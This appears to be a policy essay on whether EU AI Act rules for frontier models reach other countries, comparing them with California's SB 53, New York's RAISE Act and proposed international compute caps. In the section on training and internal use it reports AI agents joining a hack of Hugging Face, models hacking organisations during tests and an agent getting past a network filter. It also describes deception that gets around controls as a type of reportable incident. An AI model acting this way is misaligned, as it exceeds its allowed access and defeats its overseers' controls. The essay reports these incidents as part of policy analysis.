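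The Texan developer can avoid paying the fine only while it stays out of Europe. If it later sold a German carmaker a service for €8 million a year, the Commission could collect the whole fine from about eight months of the carmaker's payments.

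## Could these routes carry frontier AI safety rules abroad?

A developer with no money in Europe can ignore an AI Act fine, but most leading developers have European customers. The optimistic argument for EU rules starts with those companies and has five premises:

1. The EU's rules cover the conduct that makes frontier AI dangerous.
2. Developers apply the required safety measures everywhere.
3. The countries that take over EU rules matter to how frontier AI develops.
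4. Someone can check a developer's work and act on the findings.
5. The rules stay firm while they spread.

If all five are true, EU law makes frontier AI safer in countries that had no say in it. The conclusion can hold even if some are false. For example, if developers use the same safeguards everywhere, it matters much less whether Serbia copies the AI Act. But if the rules don't cover the dangerous conduct, spreading them achieves little by any route.

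### Do the rules cover training and internal use?

Several serious incidents in 2026 involved models under test or still in training. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July hack of Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model hacked three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

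None of this required a customer to buy a model. Companies also use new models internally before selling them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR finding that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Researchers worry most about the use of internal models for AI research, because models that design and train their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result.

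The AI Act's rules for models apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. But if the company sells the model in the EU, the duties also cover its training. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. It must also estimate the training compute before the run starts, so it may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

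The Code is equally broad. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory uses its risk assessment to decide whether to keep developing a model, as well as whether to sell or use it. But the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so a developer that cancelled a release after a bad incident could argue that the model had never come under the rules.

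For models that a company uses internally, Pistillo's most persuasive argument has four steps:

1. The company builds an unreleased model into an internal system, such as a coding agent.
2. Its staff in the EU use the system. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that its developer builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service.
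4. The duties for models therefore apply, although nobody outside the company has used the model.

The recital's exception for some purely internal processes probably does not help a frontier developer. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

The argument still has two weaknesses. It relies on a recital to extend an article that mentions only placing models on the market, and Pistillo accepts that the question remains open. It also requires a link with the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco use the coding agent and nobody in the EU uses its output, the company has put nothing into service in the EU.

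The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small, controlled laboratory work more leniently than research aimed at a product. A model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably qualify, but one that finds ways to train the company's next product faster would not. The comparison is imperfect, since some pure science is done on a huge scale (Pistillo cites CERN's particle collider), and the line between science and product development is hard to draw in AI.

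Applied to cases like those of 2026, these readings give different answers:

| Situation | Do the EU's model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU hacks someone during a later test | Very probably, because the duties last for the model's whole lifecycle |
| A model escapes during training for a planned EU release | Yes on the Commission's reading, but the developer can cite the exclusion for research before release |
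| Staff in the EU use an unreleased model | Arguably, through Recital 97 |
| A company tests or uses a model only outside the EU and never sells it there | Probably not |

A separate objection is that the Act neglects some of the worst risks even for models on the market. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* compares the Act with nine possible malicious uses of AI and finds that it extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act covers biological and chemical weapons only through its general duties on systemic risk, and it excludes military AI. The institute concludes that the Act "cannot be exported in its current form".

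That is too harsh on the EU's own rules, because the Code requires risk assessments to cover loss of control, cyberattacks and help with such weapons. But it is a fair warning to a country that copies only the Act. That country would adopt a general duty to reduce systemic risk without the Code's list or the other EU laws on online platforms and product security that fill some of the gaps.

The premise is mostly true of models being prepared for European customers, but it is doubtful for a model that a company keeps in-house in California, and that model may be the company's most capable.

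### Do developers apply the safety measures everywhere?

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that cover the whole company. These overlap heavily with the Code, although several companies wrote their first versions before the Code existed:

| Subject | What the Code asks | What companies' own frameworks contained in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Limits set before the company assesses the model | Capability thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
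| AI that automates AI research | Treat it as a source of systemic risk | Thresholds at all three companies |
| Harmful manipulation | Assess it for every model with systemic risk | Google DeepMind added it in September; OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April |
| Reporting | Send a detailed report to the AI Office | No equivalent duty, though companies published reports on their models |

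The thresholds for automated research show that the documents are similar but still leave much for each company to decide. In the versions that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic's test was whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher", while OpenAI's was whether it could speed up AI research, including improvements to itself. The Code includes the same danger but does not specify which of these tests to use.

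*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety section with what companies had already published. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This shows that much of the Code set out practices that companies had already described, though a passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it, and the comparison did not assess legal compliance.

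A match between a company's conduct and EU law is therefore poor evidence that the law caused the conduct. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes the cause even harder to identify, because one document can satisfy both the Code and the Californian law, and a company that publishes it worldwide need not say which prompted it. METR (2025) marked up a safety framework to show which passages derived from the Code, which from the Californian law, and which from neither.

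Better evidence would be a measure that a company adopted after the Code, applied outside Europe, and had no other obvious reason to adopt. Google DeepMind's new threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest. It appeared two months after the Code made it compulsory to address that risk, and the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. But Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation for some time and presented the threshold as a result of that work, so the EU may have influenced only the timing, or nothing at all.

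The Code may still make existing measures harder to drop. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code might indicate the norms that shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

A company can also have one framework and still vary its safeguards by country. EU rules are likely to change evaluation and cybersecurity worldwide, since these are hard to confine to the EU, but are much less likely to spread filters that annoy users. Any such changes would be only partly due to the EU.

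### Do the importing countries matter?

None of the six candidate countries hosts a leading frontier developer. Among the EU's close partners, the main exception is the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its head office, but the UK has left the EU and DeepMind's parent company is American. Most leading developers are in the United States. China comes next, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind. Neither country wants to join the EU, so the EU cannot use the prospect of membership, its strongest means of making governments adopt its rules, with either of them.

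Smaller countries could still host some of the computers. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker announced a data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, with a planned initial capacity of 230 megawatts and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The centre would be large by European standards, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the biggest possible training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, more than twenty times as much. On that estimate, the centre could run frontier models for customers or do part of the training, but could not train the largest models alone.

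Hosting the chips also gives Norway little power under the AI Act, even once the Act is part of EEA law, because the model rules depend on where a developer sells a model, not where it trains the model. Norway could supervise the training itself, but it would need a different kind of law, one that would not come from the EU. Belfield suggests that governments require large data centres to report how customers use them. An auditor could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips, and a late or missing response might mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

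Countries that import these rules matter more as users of frontier AI than as developers. A hospital in Belgrade or a ministry in Kyiv may rely on an American model, and copied rules on AI systems can require staff to supervise it and keep records. This protects patients and citizens but doesn't reduce the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

A candidate country could also become home to a frontier developer later. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only twice the EU's threshold, and more companies should become able to afford training at that level. But he expected the most advanced models to cost billions of dollars, and then tens of billions. A country that already had a law would be ready if a company crossed the threshold, but for now the premise is true mainly of how people use frontier AI, and not of how companies build it.

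### Who can check a frontier model?

The AI Office's powers cover new models first. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's summary of its guidelines. A court or small regulator abroad is in a much weaker position, even if its parliament has copied the Act:

| What a supervisor needs | AI Office | Small regulator outside the EU | Court outside the EU |
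|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Notification, sometimes before training starts | Only what its own law requires and the developer sends | None until someone sues |
| The developer's risk assessment | Reports from signatories of the Code; formal requests to any provider | A request that a foreign company may ignore | Documents that a party produces or the court can compel |
| Access to the model | Legal power to evaluate it, including source code | Public version, unless the developer agrees to more | Usually through experts |
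| Comparison with other developers | Information from many of them | Little | Only the case before it |
| Leverage | Fines, and withdrawal from the EU market | Loss of a small market | Loss of assets in the country |

The AI Office can compare different developers' safety reports. Suppose two companies claim that their models give no serious help to someone making a biological weapon. One tested its model for two weeks with outside biologists, and the other asked its model a list of written questions. The AI Office can ask the second company why it did less. A judge in Kyiv who saw only the second company's report might think its testing was thorough.

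The main objection is that the AI Office has not yet proved it can assess companies' tests well. Its first requests have not led to a published finding that any company's tests were inadequate. But it has the legal power to investigate further, which most regulators abroad lack.

The AI Office could also help those regulators. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with a regulator in a third country, where necessary, if the two have an arrangement that protects it. If the Commission found a dangerous flaw in a model, it could warn the Serbian regulator, which could then tell hospitals to stop using the model. Serbia would not need its own weapons experts, but it would depend on the Commission's willingness to share and would still have no power over the developer.

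The EU's rules are therefore enforceable, but only for the EU market. People elsewhere benefit if the developer fixes the model in every market or if the Commission shares what it learns.

### Will the rules stay firm?

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before much of it applied. Elcano's analysis, written when the changes were still a proposal, warned that delay and narrower coverage would damage the Act's reputation as a model. It also pointed out that foreign governments want to see whether the Act works, which nobody can tell until its provisions are in force.

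The amendments left the duties for frontier models largely intact, and the Commission's powers over models began on the original date. Some of the rules are also hard for a company to stall. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but under the guidelines it must comply while the Commission considers the argument. It also cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk.

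Other parts are meant to change. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. As the best models improve, the level of ability that puts a model in the strictest category rises too. The Commission can also rewrite its guidelines.

This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but its effects abroad depend on how the rule got there. When the EU relaxes a rule, a company that follows EU rules worldwide can extend the change to its customers in Brazil with its next release. But if Brazil has copied the old rule into its own law, that rule stays in force until Brazil's parliament changes it, and in the meantime it can be stricter than the EU's version or out of date.

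Political pressure is the harder test. American trade threats have not yet stopped the Commission from questioning American developers, but the Commission has not yet fined one or ordered one to withdraw a model. The frontier rules have been firm on paper for only a short time, so it is too early to rely on them for a decade.

### Law in the developers' home states

An American developer would find it much harder to leave the United States than the European market. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

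Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 deals expressly with internal use. As Pistillo points out, a large developer must assess and manage catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models. It must also regularly send the state a summary of those assessments. The law therefore covers an engineer's use of an unreleased model in San Francisco, whether or not anyone in Europe uses that model.

But SB 53 might not have required a report on an incident like the Hugging Face hack, because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A hack that injures nobody could fall outside both descriptions. When an incident qualifies, the developer has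 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Like the EU's, these laws matter outside their own states because a company is unlikely to train one model for New York and another for Ohio.

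Penalties in California and New York are far smaller than in the EU. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's ceiling is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can also order changes to a model or have it withdrawn, while California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication, reporting and fines. But California has easier access to local companies, because its attorney general can sue them in a local court and collect the penalty there.

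California's and the EU's rules are compatible, but neither side formally recognises compliance with the other's. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of international standards, which allows them to draw on the EU's work. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but has no similar provision for EU rules. METR's marked-up text suggests that a company can reuse most of its EU framework in California, but the company must still satisfy California's requirements separately.

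The federal government is the biggest threat to these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether these laws survive depends on Congress and the courts.

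If Congress removed the state laws and did not replace them, the AI Act would matter more as the main binding check on American developers, but it would still not cover much of their internal use of AI. If Congress passed a strong federal law, it could cover training, internal use and sale to customers anywhere, and an American regulator could enforce it. Such a law would regulate American developers better than anything the EU can export. It would not bind a Chinese developer that stayed out of the American market, and the equivalent for that developer would be Chinese law.

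### Direct agreement between states

Governments could also agree on limits without waiting for one side's rules to spread. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would check whether each country supervises frontier developers properly. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips. As in EU accession, governments would adopt rules to obtain a benefit, in this case the chips that frontier developers need. The scheme would work only while advanced chips remained essential and a few friendly countries controlled their supply.

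Finke considers a stricter agreement, in which NATO members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would apply to training itself, so the parties would not have to argue about whether a company had placed the model on a market. Models below the cap would still improve through better data and methods, so progress would continue.

The parties would also need to decide when to relax it. Finke reviews agreements including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and finds that none specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should end. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of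 a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

Enforcement would be weak in the scenario Finke considers, where no party can shut down another's chips. A government that broke the agreement would mainly lose its reputation as a reliable partner. A small country can sue or fine a company on its own territory, but nobody could easily compel the United States or China. The agreement would therefore work only if each government believed that unrestricted development was dangerous to itself and could check that the others were keeping to the cap.
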